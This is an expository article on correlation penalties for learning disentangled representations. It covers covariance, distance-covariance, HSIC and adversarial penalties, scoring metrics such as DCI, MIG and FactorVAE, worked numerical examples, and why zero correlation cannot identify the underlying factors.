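# Correlation penalties for disentangled representations, and what they achieve without labels

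## Factors, representations and degrees of independence

A correlation penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The term grows when different parts of the network's internal representation vary together. Researchers add it hoping that each part will represent a separate underlying property of the data, with one number for an object's size, say, and another for its colour. The training data often have no labels for these properties. Statistical independence among the numbers in a representation is easily confused with a match between those numbers and the properties that produced the data, but the two are different. Whether the penalty can find the properties without labels depends on that difference.

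### Factors and representations

Suppose a program generates images of single shapes on a plain background by choosing a size, a position and a colour for each image and then drawing the result. Size, position and colour are the *factors of variation*, the underlying quantities that generate the data. Most work on the subject assumes this two-step process. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write it as drawing a vector of factors from a probability distribution and then drawing an observation given those factors. Real test sets are similar to this example. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used the 2D Shapes dataset, which contains 737,280 images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions.

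A *representation* is the vector that a network computes from an input, and each number in it is a coordinate. A 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixels, while its representation may have ten coordinates. A *module* is a part of a network with its own output vector. Examples include each of two encoder branches that process the same image, each of the "experts" among which some networks divide their inputs, and an output head that predicts one named concept.

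An *autoencoder* consists of two networks: an encoder that turns an image into a short vector, and a decoder that turns the vector back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This objective doesn't tie colour to any particular coordinate of the vector. The decoder can work just as well when every coordinate mixes size, position and colour, provided it can undo the mixing.

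A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, replaces the single vector with a probability distribution. For each image $x$ the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder works from a random sample $z$ of the resulting Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid x)$. Training maximises, on average over the images,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

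The left-hand term rewards good reconstruction. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. It pulls the encoder's output towards a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. After training, as Locatello and colleagues point out, users normally discard the sampling and keep the mean as the representation, so the vector they use is not quite the one that the training objective shaped.

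A representation is *disentangled* when each coordinate responds to one factor and not to the others. In the running example, making the shape larger would change only one coordinate. Any coordinate may represent size, and its value may either rise or fall as the shape grows. The definition also allows groups, so a module of several coordinates may represent horizontal and vertical position together. No formal definition is generally accepted, and Kim and Mnih call their own version of the definition above simplistic because it does not allow for correlated factors or hierarchies among factors.

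### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The *covariance* of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)=\mathbb{E}\big[(u-\mathbb{E}u)(v-\mathbb{E}v)\big].$$

It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In training, the average runs over a batch, the few dozen or few thousand examples that the network processes at one step. Covariance depends on units. If a network halves all its outputs, every covariance falls to a quarter of its value although the relation between the outputs has not changed. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes this effect and gives the *correlation*,

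$$\rho(u,v)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_v},$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and has no value at all if either variable is constant. For two modules, the table of covariances between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other is their *cross-covariance*.

Two variables are *uncorrelated* when their covariance is zero. This rules out a linear relation between them, but not other kinds of dependence. Let $z$ be the horizontal position of the shape, uniform on $[-1,1]$, and suppose a network outputs both $z$ and $z^2$. The mean of $z$ is zero, so the covariance of the two outputs is the average of $z\cdot z^2=z^3$, which is also zero because positive and negative values cancel. Yet $z$ determines $z^2$ completely, and $z^2$ determines $z$ up to its sign. A network could therefore spend two coordinates on one factor, and a penalty on their covariance would be zero.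 Zero covariance does guarantee independence in special cases, notably when the two variables are jointly Gaussian or when each takes only two values, but a trained network's outputs need not meet either condition.

A stricter condition is *pairwise independence*, under which no variable carries any information, linear or not, about any other single variable. It still allows relations among three or more variables. For example, in a simplified set of images, the shape is either small or large and sits either left or right, with all four combinations equally likely. Size and position are then two bits, and a third bit can be defined as their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ.

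| Image | Size $s$ | Position $p$ | $s$ XOR $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| small, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| large, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large, right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose three bits take the values (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) with equal probability. They are pairwise independent, because all four combinations of any two bits are equally likely. But they are not mutually independent, because any two bits determine the third. *Mutual independence* means that the joint distribution equals the product of the separate distributions, but here (0, 0, 0) has probability 1/4, while the product gives 1/8. The usual measure of this difference is *total correlation*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and that product. It equals one bit in this example, even though every measure of dependence between two of the variables is zero.

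Mutual independence does not make a representation disentangled. Suppose the network outputs two coordinates, the size bit $s$ and the bit $s$ XOR $p$. They are mutually independent and together preserve everything about the image, but changing either the size or the position alone flips the XOR coordinate. Disentanglement depends on how the coordinates relate to the factors, and the distribution of the coordinates does not determine that relation. More generally, Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor. The simplest case is rotating a pair of independent Gaussian variables of equal variance.

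A representation's dimensions can be independent because they hold no information about the data. Kim and Mnih note that this happens when a VAE's encoder outputs the prior for every image, which makes total correlation zero.

A perfectly disentangled representation can also have correlated coordinates. If the large shapes in a collection tend to be red, the size and colour coordinates will correlate because the factors themselves do. Kim and Mnih state that they want independent coordinates because they assume the factors vary independently. When the factors are correlated, a penalty on correlation discourages the correct representation.

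### What "without supervision" covers

In the strictest sense, unsupervised learning means that the algorithm sees only the images, with no labels for size, position or colour and no information about how one image relates to another. The theorem just described applies to this setting, and Locatello and colleagues confine their study to it.

Many methods that avoid full labelling still use more information than unlabelled data alone. Some use labels for only a few factors. In the running example, a person might label the colour of a thousand images but not their size or position. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) reports tests of this kind with 100 and with 1,000 labels for the attributes of interest. It requires the rest of the representation to be informative about the unlabelled attributes and not to reveal the labelled ones, but does not require it to separate the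 unlabelled attributes from each other.

Other methods have no labels but do have side information about how the observations came about. A video of the drifting shape has a time order, and two photographs of the same shape form a pair of views. Much of the theory here comes from independent component analysis, the study of how to recover independent source signals from mixtures of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) gathers several such cases into one framework by adding an observed auxiliary variable $u$, which may be the past of a time series or, for image patches, the location of the patch. The sources then need to be independent only once $u$ is known:

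$$p(s_1,\dots,s_D\mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p(s_i\mid u).$$

*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives a time stamp and a second, randomly perturbed view of the same item as examples of $u$. The method trains a classifier on targets that it constructs from the data, so it needs no class labels. People often call such methods unsupervised, which is correct in the sense that nobody annotated the data. But the time stamps and pairings provide information that a shuffled set of images lacks, so success with them is not evidence of what a correlation penalty can do on its own.

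### Scoring a representation against known factors

When the true factors are known, as they are for images drawn by a program, researchers can measure how well a representation matches them. Three scores are common in the literature and still in use. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports all three, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports two.

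The DCI framework, named for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, comes from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams. It begins by training a predictor of each factor from the whole representation and noting how much the predictor relies on each coordinate. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the exact form. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor sum to one, and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s total importance that goes to factor $j$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement score is

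$$D=\sum_i \rho_i\,\big(1-H_K(P_{i\cdot})\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}R_{ij},$$

where $H_K$ is entropy, a measure of spread, with logarithms to base $K$. A coordinate that matters for one factor only contributes a perfect 1, and a coordinate that matters equally for all of them contributes 0. Completeness reverses the calculation and measures whether each factor sits in a single coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

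The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, needs no trained predictor. Mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ measures how much knowing coordinate $z_j$ reduces uncertainty about factor $v_k$, and it is zero only if the two are independent. For each factor, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, take the most informative coordinate, $z_{j^{(k)}}$, and subtract the information in the runner-up:

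$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j^{(k)}}I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The subtraction detects mixtures. If two coordinates each hold half of size and half of colour, both are fairly informative about size, so the gap between them is small.

Kim and Mnih devised the FactorVAE score after finding a fault in an earlier one by Irina Higgins and colleagues, which could reach 100% when a representation had missed one of the factors altogether. Their procedure fixes one factor, for instance colour, and generates a batch of images in which everything else varies. It then encodes the batch, divides each coordinate by its usual standard deviation, and notes which coordinate varied least. In a disentangled representation that is the colour coordinate, which did not vary at all.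 Many such batches fill a table $V$, where $V_{dk}$ counts how often coordinate $d$ varied least while factor $k$ was fixed. Each coordinate is then matched to the factor with the most votes, and the score is the accuracy of this matching on $N$ new batches, in the notation of *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018):

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(k_n=\arg\max_j V_{d_n,j}\big).$$

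Guessing at random gives $1/K$, so a FactorVAE score of 0.5 on two factors is worthless, while a MIG of 0.5 is not.

The three scores can differ widely for the same representation, so a value means little unless the score is named. For the entangled pair of coordinates from the table, $s$ and $s$ XOR $p$, MIG is 0.5 because one coordinate fully captures the size bit but neither coordinate alone carries any information about position. The FactorVAE score is 0.75 if ties are broken at random. DCI disentanglement is about 0.31 if the predictor divides the credit for position evenly between the two coordinates.

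Each score can also mislead. Eastwood and colleagues observe that a linear mixture of the factors can receive $D=0$ even when it loses no information and a linear predictor recovers every factor perfectly. That score is correct as a measure of disentanglement, but it does not imply a loss of content. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy because a coordinate that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly can still lower the score; in its example, DCI gives 0.6. Scores that are too high are more worrying. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial representations with known properties and found that DCI disentanglement stayed perfect when nine of ten factors had vanished. Reporting it without informativeness can hide that loss.

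Joshi and colleagues found that correlation among the true factors lowers the DCI disentanglement score even when a representation has recovered those factors. Standard benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they draw each factor independently. Kim and Mnih warn that their own score is unsuitable when the factors are not independent.

All three scores need the true factors. DCI trains its predictors on them, MIG compares coordinates with them, and the FactorVAE score requires images in which one of them stays fixed. A method may therefore train without labels but still depend on them for its reported success, if its developers used such a score to choose among training runs. For data with no recorded factors, the only option Kim and Mnih saw in 2018 was to change one coordinate at a time, decode the result and look at the images. They considered this too subjective and too slow for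 comparing algorithms, and called for a score that works without the true factors, since unsupervised methods are meant for data where those factors aren't recorded.

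## Where correlation penalties came from and how they are computed

Correlation penalties go back to a hypothesis about the senses. The physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) discussed three things that the relay stations between a sense organ and the brain might do with incoming signals. They might detect "passwords", patterns of special significance to the animal. They might act as filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or they might recode the signals to reduce redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, for instance, so cells that each respond to one point largely duplicate each other's signals. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that he had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons in his original hypothesis, but had been right to draw attention to redundancy.

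### From redundancy to factorial codes

In 1989 Barlow and two colleagues gave the idea a precise goal, the *factorial code*, which is a reversible recoding of the input into mutually independent symbols. They offered only heuristic search methods for finding one. Schmidhuber's *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992) proposed training a neural network to find such a code.

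In this scheme each output unit $y_i$ has a partner, a small network $P_i$ that receives the outputs of all the other units and predicts $y_i$ from them. Two kinds of training step alternate. One adjusts the predictors to reduce the total squared error

$$V=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_p\big(P_i^{\,p}-y_i^{\,p}\big)^2,$$

where $p$ runs over the input patterns. The other adjusts the units to increase the same error. A unit that duplicates another is easy to predict, so this second step pushes it towards some aspect of the input that the other units do not carry. An optional decoder keeps the code reversible.

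Schmidhuber pointed out that earlier neural methods removed only linear redundancy. If one unit equals the exclusive-or of two others, a linear predictor cannot detect the relation, but a predictor with hidden units can. He hoped for something close to what researchers now call disentanglement. For images of several objects that move independently, different symbols would represent the positions of different objects.

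But a factorial code need not look like that. The entangled pair from the earlier example, the size bit and the exclusive-or of size and position, meets all three of Schmidhuber's criteria because its symbols are binary, determine the input, and are independent of each other.

### Penalties on covariance

Penalising covariance directly is simpler, because it needs no predictors. Barak Pearlmutter and Geoffrey Hinton used a cross-correlation term for unsupervised learning in 1986, as did Yoshua Bengio and James Bergstra in 2009. The version that most later work on disentanglement cites is XCov, from Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014), in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks*. They split the output of an autoencoder's encoder into two modules. One, $\hat y$, predicts a class label, such as which digit an image shows. The other, $z$, holds whatever else the decoder needs,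 such as slant and stroke width. The penalty is half the sum of all squared covariances between the two:

$$\mathrm{XCov}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat y_i^{\,n}-\bar{\hat y}_i)(z_j^{\,n}-\bar z_j)\Big]^2.$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ examples of the batch, and a bar marks an average over the batch. The full training loss adds this penalty to a reconstruction error and a classification error, each with its own weight, so labels fix the content of one module from the start. Cheung and colleagues wanted to keep information about the class out of $z$, and judged the result mainly by looking at generated digits and faces. The formula contains no covariances *within* $z$, so it does not encourage the model to separate slant from width.

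DeCov has nearly the same form and a different purpose. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, had noticed that the gap between training and validation accuracy in an image classifier shrank together with the covariance among its hidden units, and asked whether reducing the covariance would reduce the gap. Their penalty compares the units of one hidden layer with each other, and a network can have it on several layers at once. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of one such layer over the batch, then

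$$\mathrm{DeCov}=\frac{1}{2}\big(\lVert C\rVert_F^2-\lVert\mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\big)=\sum_{i<j}C_{ij}^2.$$

The subtraction leaves out the variances on the diagonal because there was no reason to shrink them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the penalty raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 79.7% and cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 24.8 points to 9.1.

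A second experiment is more relevant to separating factors. Cogswell and colleagues placed two handwritten digits side by side and made the right digit depend on the left one in the training set but not in the test set. With the penalty, accuracy on the right digit rose from 96.8% to 98.0%, a larger gain than on the left digit. This training also used labels for both digits, and the experiment did not examine whether individual hidden units came to represent one digit each.

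Mikael Kågebäck and Olof Mogren then proposed a penalty on the covariance between a hidden layer's dimensions, with the stated aim of disentangling them. They also presented it as a way to estimate how many dimensions are needed to represent the data, because the penalty switches off the superfluous ones.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, brought the idea to the variational autoencoder, with no labels at all. Their starting point was independence. Averaging the encoder's output distributions over all images gives a distribution $q(z)$, and they wanted it to factorise into one distribution per coordinate, as the prior does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q(z)$ and the prior has no closed form, and estimating it would have required a further network and adversarial training. So they matched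 covariances instead, as a tractable substitute. The covariance of $z$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]=\mathbb{E}_x[\Sigma(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)],$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the encoder's mean for image $x$ and $\Sigma(x)$ is the covariance of the noise that it adds when sampling. DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariance of the means:

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]\big]_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i\big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]\big]_{ii}-1\big)^2.$$

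DIP-VAE-II penalises the covariance of the samples:

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]\big]_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i\big(\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{q(z)}[z]\big]_{ii}-1\big)^2.$$

Since $\Sigma(x)$ is normally diagonal, the two variants have the same off-diagonal sum and differ only in which variances they push toward one. DIP-VAE-I uses the variances of the means, and DIP-VAE-II uses those of the sampled coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have the same mean for every image, with variance 0.1 across images, and each has noise of variance 0.9. The means, which users normally keep as the representation, have a correlation of 1, but DIP-VAE-II's off-diagonal term is only $0.02\,\lambda_{od}$. Its diagonal term is zero because each sampled coordinate has variance 1. For the same encoder, DIP-VAE-I adds a diagonal penalty of $1.62\,\lambda_d$ because the means have variance 0.1.

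Kumar and colleagues nevertheless recommended DIP-VAE-II when there are more coordinates than factors. DIP-VAE-I forces every coordinate's mean to vary, which can split one factor across several coordinates, whereas DIP-VAE-II lets a spare coordinate contain only noise.

### A batch of five images

A small case shows what such a penalty does during training. Let two modules have one coordinate each, $a$ and $b$, with these outputs for five images:

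| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $a-\bar a$ | $b-\bar b$ | Product | Gradient for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 8, so the covariance is 8/5 = 1.6 and XCov is ½ × 1.6² = 1.28. Both variances are 2, which makes the correlation 0.8. Differentiating XCov with respect to the output $b_n$ for image $n$ gives

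$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{XCov}}{\partial b_n}=\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)\,(a_n-\bar a)=0.32\,(a_n-\bar a).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises $b$ for images where $a$ is below its average and lowers $b$ where $a$ is above it. With $a$ fixed and a step size of 1, the new values of $b$ are 2.64, 1.32, 3, 4.68 and 3.36, and the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.62. Further steps bring $b$ to 3.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2 and 2.4, where the covariance is zero. These are the original values of $b$ minus the part that a straight-line fit on $a$ accounts for.

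In the process, the variance of $b$ has dropped from 2 to 0.72. If both outputs move in small steps, each ends with a variance of 1.2. Kumar and colleagues observed this shrinkage in general, which is why their penalty includes a term for the diagonal. A real network computes the outputs for different images with the same weights, so they cannot move this freely, but the penalty pushes them in the same directions.

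Cogswell and colleagues interpret DeCov's gradient similarly. The gradient for one unit is a sum over the other units, where each term is the covariance between the two units multiplied by the other unit's deviation from its average on the current example. A unit that responds only to cats' ears stays near its average on most images, so it rarely affects the others.

The calculation does not use the true factors, so the same ten numbers would produce the same gradient whether $a$ were pure size and $b$ pure colour, or each were a mixture of the two.

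### Penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence

Zero covariance leaves nonlinear relations in place, and several penalties replace it with a measure that does not. Song, Koyejo and Zhang (2019), in *Learning Controllable Disentangled Representations with Decorrelation Regularization*, used *distance covariance* in a labelled autoencoder much like that of Cheung and colleagues. The method compares distances between examples. For every pair of examples $n$ and $m$ in the batch, it computes the distance $a_{nm}$ between their outputs in one module and the distance $b_{nm}$ between their outputs in the other. It then centres each table by subtracting the row mean and the column mean and adding back the overall mean:

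$$A_{nm}=a_{nm}-\bar a_{n\cdot}-\bar a_{\cdot m}+\bar a_{\cdot\cdot}\,,\qquad \mathrm{dCov}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n,m}A_{nm}B_{nm},$$

with $B$ built from $b$ in the same way. For whole distributions with finite means, as opposed to batches, the result is zero only when the two modules are independent. Suppose a position takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and a second output is its square. Their covariance is zero, but their squared distance covariance is 0.448.

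The *Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion*, or HSIC, which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses similarities where distance covariance uses distances. Let $K_{nm}$ be the similarity of examples $n$ and $m$ in the first module, often the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert u_n-u_m\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $u_n$ is the module's output for example $n$, and let $L$ be the corresponding table for the second module. Then

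$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{N}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where multiplying by $H$ does the centring. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC too is zero only under independence. The choice of kernel matters a great deal. If similarity is the plain inner product of the outputs, HSIC is the sum of squared cross-covariances, exactly twice XCov. A Gaussian kernel whose width $\sigma$ is very large behaves almost the same way, and so loses most of its ability to detect nonlinear relations.

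Both measures compare two blocks of outputs. Summing either one over all pairs of single coordinates still misses an exclusive-or relation among three coordinates. Detecting it requires comparing each coordinate with all the others jointly. Schmidhuber's predictors make this comparison, and recent work has returned to them. NashAE (Yeats and colleagues, 2022) attaches one regression network per coordinate to an autoencoder and trains the encoder to reduce the covariance between the true and predicted coordinates.

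De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, trained small networks to predict each coordinate $z_i$ from the remaining ones, and trained the encoder to increase the prediction error:

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2.$$

The predictors have parameters $\phi$ and the encoder has parameters $\theta$. An encoder could raise this error without limit by enlarging its outputs, so De Plaen and colleagues first standardise every coordinate to mean zero and variance one. The average error per coordinate is then one when the predictors can do no better than guess the mean. In a test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, linear and two-layer predictors both brought the average absolute correlation down to about 0.01. The two-layer predictors left much less nonlinear dependence, with a squared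 distance correlation (distance covariance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) of 0.0006, compared with 0.0029 for the linear predictors.

De Plaen and colleagues also trained a classifier using only the shape labels of Clevr-4, a set of synthetic images in which shape, texture, colour and object count vary independently, with ten classes each. They then measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the other properties from the trained classifier's representation. They used a version of the penalty that stops once the prediction error reaches a set margin. The penalty raised accuracy from 25.0% to 83.7% on texture and from 16.4% to 100% on colour, but only from 36.1% to 39.6% on count. This is good evidence that the penalty keeps information that a classifier would otherwise discard. However, a nearest-neighbour test uses the whole vector, so it doesn't show whether colour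 has its own coordinate. De Plaen and colleagues considered disentanglement ill-defined and did not pursue it.

Without labels, the adversarial method lost nearly all its advantage over linear decorrelation. On Clevr-4, it came within about three points of VICReg, which penalises ordinary covariance, on every property. VICReg's representation had the lower squared distance correlation, 0.035 against 0.081. On the full ImageNet collection, a linear classifier reached 63.2% on the adversarial method's features and 73.2% on VICReg's.

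The adversarial measure also misses any dependence that leaves the average unchanged, because a predictor trained on squared error estimates an average. Schmidhuber had noted this limitation for codes with real-valued units. For example, if two coordinates describe points spread evenly around a circle, each determines the size of the other but not its sign. The best prediction of either is therefore always zero, and the encoder receives no signal that they are related.

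### Rescaling, sampling noise and collapse

A network can lower an unnormalised penalty without changing the relation the penalty is meant to remove. Suppose that, in the batch of five, the encoder divides every value of $b$ by ten and the decoder multiplies it by ten. The reconstruction is the same and the correlation is still 0.8, but the covariance falls from 1.6 to 0.16, and XCov falls a hundredfold, from 1.28 to 0.0128. In the networks of Cheung and colleagues, $\hat y$ consists of probabilities, which have a fixed scale, but $z$ is a linear output and can shrink. Distance covariance, as Song and colleagues use it, has a milder form of the same weakness, since the squared version falls only tenfold.

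Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations of its two variables stops an encoder from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking its outputs, as does holding the variances near a target. A variational autoencoder already has some protection if its noise scale stays fixed, because shrinking the means then makes them harder to decode.

Sampling noise keeps every correlation penalty estimated from a finite batch above zero on average, even when the variables are independent. The squared sample correlation of two independent variables averages about $1/(N-1)$ in a batch of $N$ samples, or 0.0204 when $N = 50$. Independent modules of 10 and 100 coordinates form 1,000 pairs, so at that batch size their squared correlations add up to about 20. Cheung and colleagues reported no problems with batches as small as 50. Their network for face images had 7 expression outputs and 793 other coordinates,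 which form 5,551 pairs, so with 50 samples noise alone would have produced a sum of about 113.

The noise also lets training keep lowering an unnormalised penalty when there is no dependence left to remove, because the expected squared covariance of two independent coordinates is roughly $\sigma_a^2\sigma_b^2/N$, which falls as their variances shrink. A wide layer cannot reach zero on a small batch, because at most 49 coordinates can vary across 50 examples and still all be uncorrelated with each other. Nonlinear measures can also stay above zero on a small batch when there is no dependence. If the five positions and five squares above were a batch and were paired at random, the squared distance covariance would average 0.704, which is more than the 0.448 of the true pairing.

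Even independent variables show some correlation in a finite sample, and it shrinks slowly as the batch grows. In *Tuning-Free Disentanglement via Projection*, Bai and Duan (2019) noted that two independent Gaussian variables still have a correlation of around 0.001 in a million samples. They argued that once correlations reach this level, increasing the penalty's weight only worsens reconstruction. They replaced the penalty with a final layer that rotates and rescales the encoder's means until their sample covariances are zero. On a set of 1,900 face images, this layer reduced correlations to about $10^{-7}$, whereas a heavily weighted penalty reached only $10^{-2}$. Reconstruction error was 344.0 for the ordinary variational autoencoder, 346.2 with the extra layer and 350.1 with the penalty.

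Collapse, in which units become constant, is the limiting case of shrinkage. A constant has zero covariance with everything, and Cogswell and colleagues acknowledge that setting all of a layer's weights to zero attains the global minimum of DeCov. A classification or reconstruction loss prevents complete collapse, since classification and reconstruction from a constant representation are poor, but it does not necessarily prevent partial collapse. Schmidhuber observed that a single real-valued unit can in theory encode the entire input, in which case the independence requirement would force all the other units to be constant.

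A variance term keeps coordinates from becoming constant, but it does not determine which factors they vary with. In an example from De Plaen and colleagues, two independent factors $v_1$ and $v_2$, each with variance one, generate three uncorrelated measurements: $5v_1$, a cosine of $v_1$ scaled to variance 4.5, and $v_2$. Principal component analysis looks for uncorrelated directions of greatest variance. If allowed two coordinates, it keeps the first two measurements. Both are functions of $v_1$, so $v_2$ is lost.

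### Computing cost

The computation is negligible for small representations. A covariance matrix for 10 coordinates and a batch of 64 takes 6,400 multiplications, while one for 8,192 coordinates and a batch of 2,048 takes about 137 billion and has 67 million entries. In the table, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths of two modules, $d$ is the width of a whole layer, and $h$ is the number of hidden units in each predictor. The second column describes whole distributions, without sampling noise.

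| Penalty | Zero when | Effect of shrinking one module tenfold | Work per batch grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCov | all cross-covariances are zero | falls 100-fold | $N d_1 d_2$ |
| Squared distance covariance | the modules are independent | falls 10-fold | $N^2(d_1+d_2)$ |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel of fixed width | the modules are independent | falls up to about 100-fold | $N^2(d_1+d_2)$ |
| Predictors on standardised outputs | no coordinate's average depends on the others | none | $N d^2 h$ |

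Distance covariance and HSIC take little compute for wide modules but a lot for large batches, which is a problem because large batches are the main remedy for sampling noise. The adversarial method needs one predictor per coordinate, and De Plaen and colleagues run all the predictors at once as a single grouped convolution to use the hardware efficiently.

Yutaro Shigeto and colleagues found a shortcut for linear penalties in 2023. Instead of squaring each covariance separately, they first add up the entries of the covariance matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges:

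$$s_k=\sum_{i=1}^{d} C_{i,\,(i+k)\bmod d}\,,\qquad k=1,\dots,d-1,$$

and penalise the sums $s_k$. These sums are the circular correlation of the representation with itself, averaged over the batch, and the fast Fourier transform computes them without ever forming the matrix. The work grows as $N d\log d$ instead of $N d^2$, a saving of roughly 600-fold at 8,192 coordinates if one ignores constant factors. In exchange the constraint is weaker, because covariances of 0.5 and −0.5 on the same diagonal cancel. Shigeto and colleagues therefore shuffle the order of the coordinates during training, so that the same entries do not keep meeting in the same sum.

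### Linear penalties under the name of independence

Kumar and colleagues presented decorrelation as a substitute for independence, and Song and colleagues stated that minimising XCov encourages only decorrelation. Recent applied papers are often less careful. In *CaberNet*, Zhai, Xue and colleagues (2025) predict the energy use of heating and cooling systems in unseen buildings. They assume that the latent factors are mutually independent, and claim to "promote independence" by shrinking the average absolute correlation between coordinates. That average can be zero for a position and its square, even though the position determines the square. The formula as printed also does not subtract the means, so it gives correlations only if the coordinates already average zero. CaberNet had the lowest prediction error on all six test sites, but the relevant ablation removes the independence term together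 with two others, so it cannot isolate the effect of the independence term.

In *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning from a Causal Inference Perspective*, Mai and Han (2026) split the representation of speech, video or text into a part that should predict a speaker's sentiment reliably and a part specific to the recording conditions. Their theorem requires minimal mutual information between the parts. Their implementation makes the parts orthogonal, which they describe as zero linear correlation and as "promoting the statistical independence" of the two. They concede that orthogonality is only necessary for independence, and they add reconstruction and invariance terms. The orthogonality term did help prediction on one sentiment benchmark, where removing it lowered two-class accuracy from 89.6% to 86.9%.

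As printed, though, their matrix compares examples rather than coordinates. Suppose that for every recording one part outputs $(c,c,-c,-c)$ and the other outputs $(c,-c,c,-c)$, where $c$ varies from recording to recording. Every entry of the matrix is then zero, so the penalty is at its minimum even though both parts encode the same number, $c$.

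## What the mathematics says zero correlation can determine

Suppose training brings the penalty to zero, every coordinate of the representation has variance one, and the decoder reconstructs every image without error. If every representation that met these conditions were disentangled, training would have recovered the factors of variation. Factors are *identifiable* when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. A better optimiser or a larger dataset therefore cannot make up for its absence.

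### White data stay white under every rotation

*Whitening* is a linear transformation that gives every coordinate variance one and every pair of coordinates covariance zero. Let $z$ be a whitened representation with mean zero, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]=I$. Let $R$ be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, for which $RR^{\top}=I$. The covariance matrix of the rotated representation $Rz$ is

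$$\mathbb{E}\big[Rz(Rz)^{\top}\big]=R\,\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]\,R^{\top}=RR^{\top}=I.$$

The rotated representation is as white as the original. XCov, DeCov and DIP-VAE-I depend only on the covariance matrix of the representation, so they have the same value for both. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them either, because a flexible decoder can undo the rotation.

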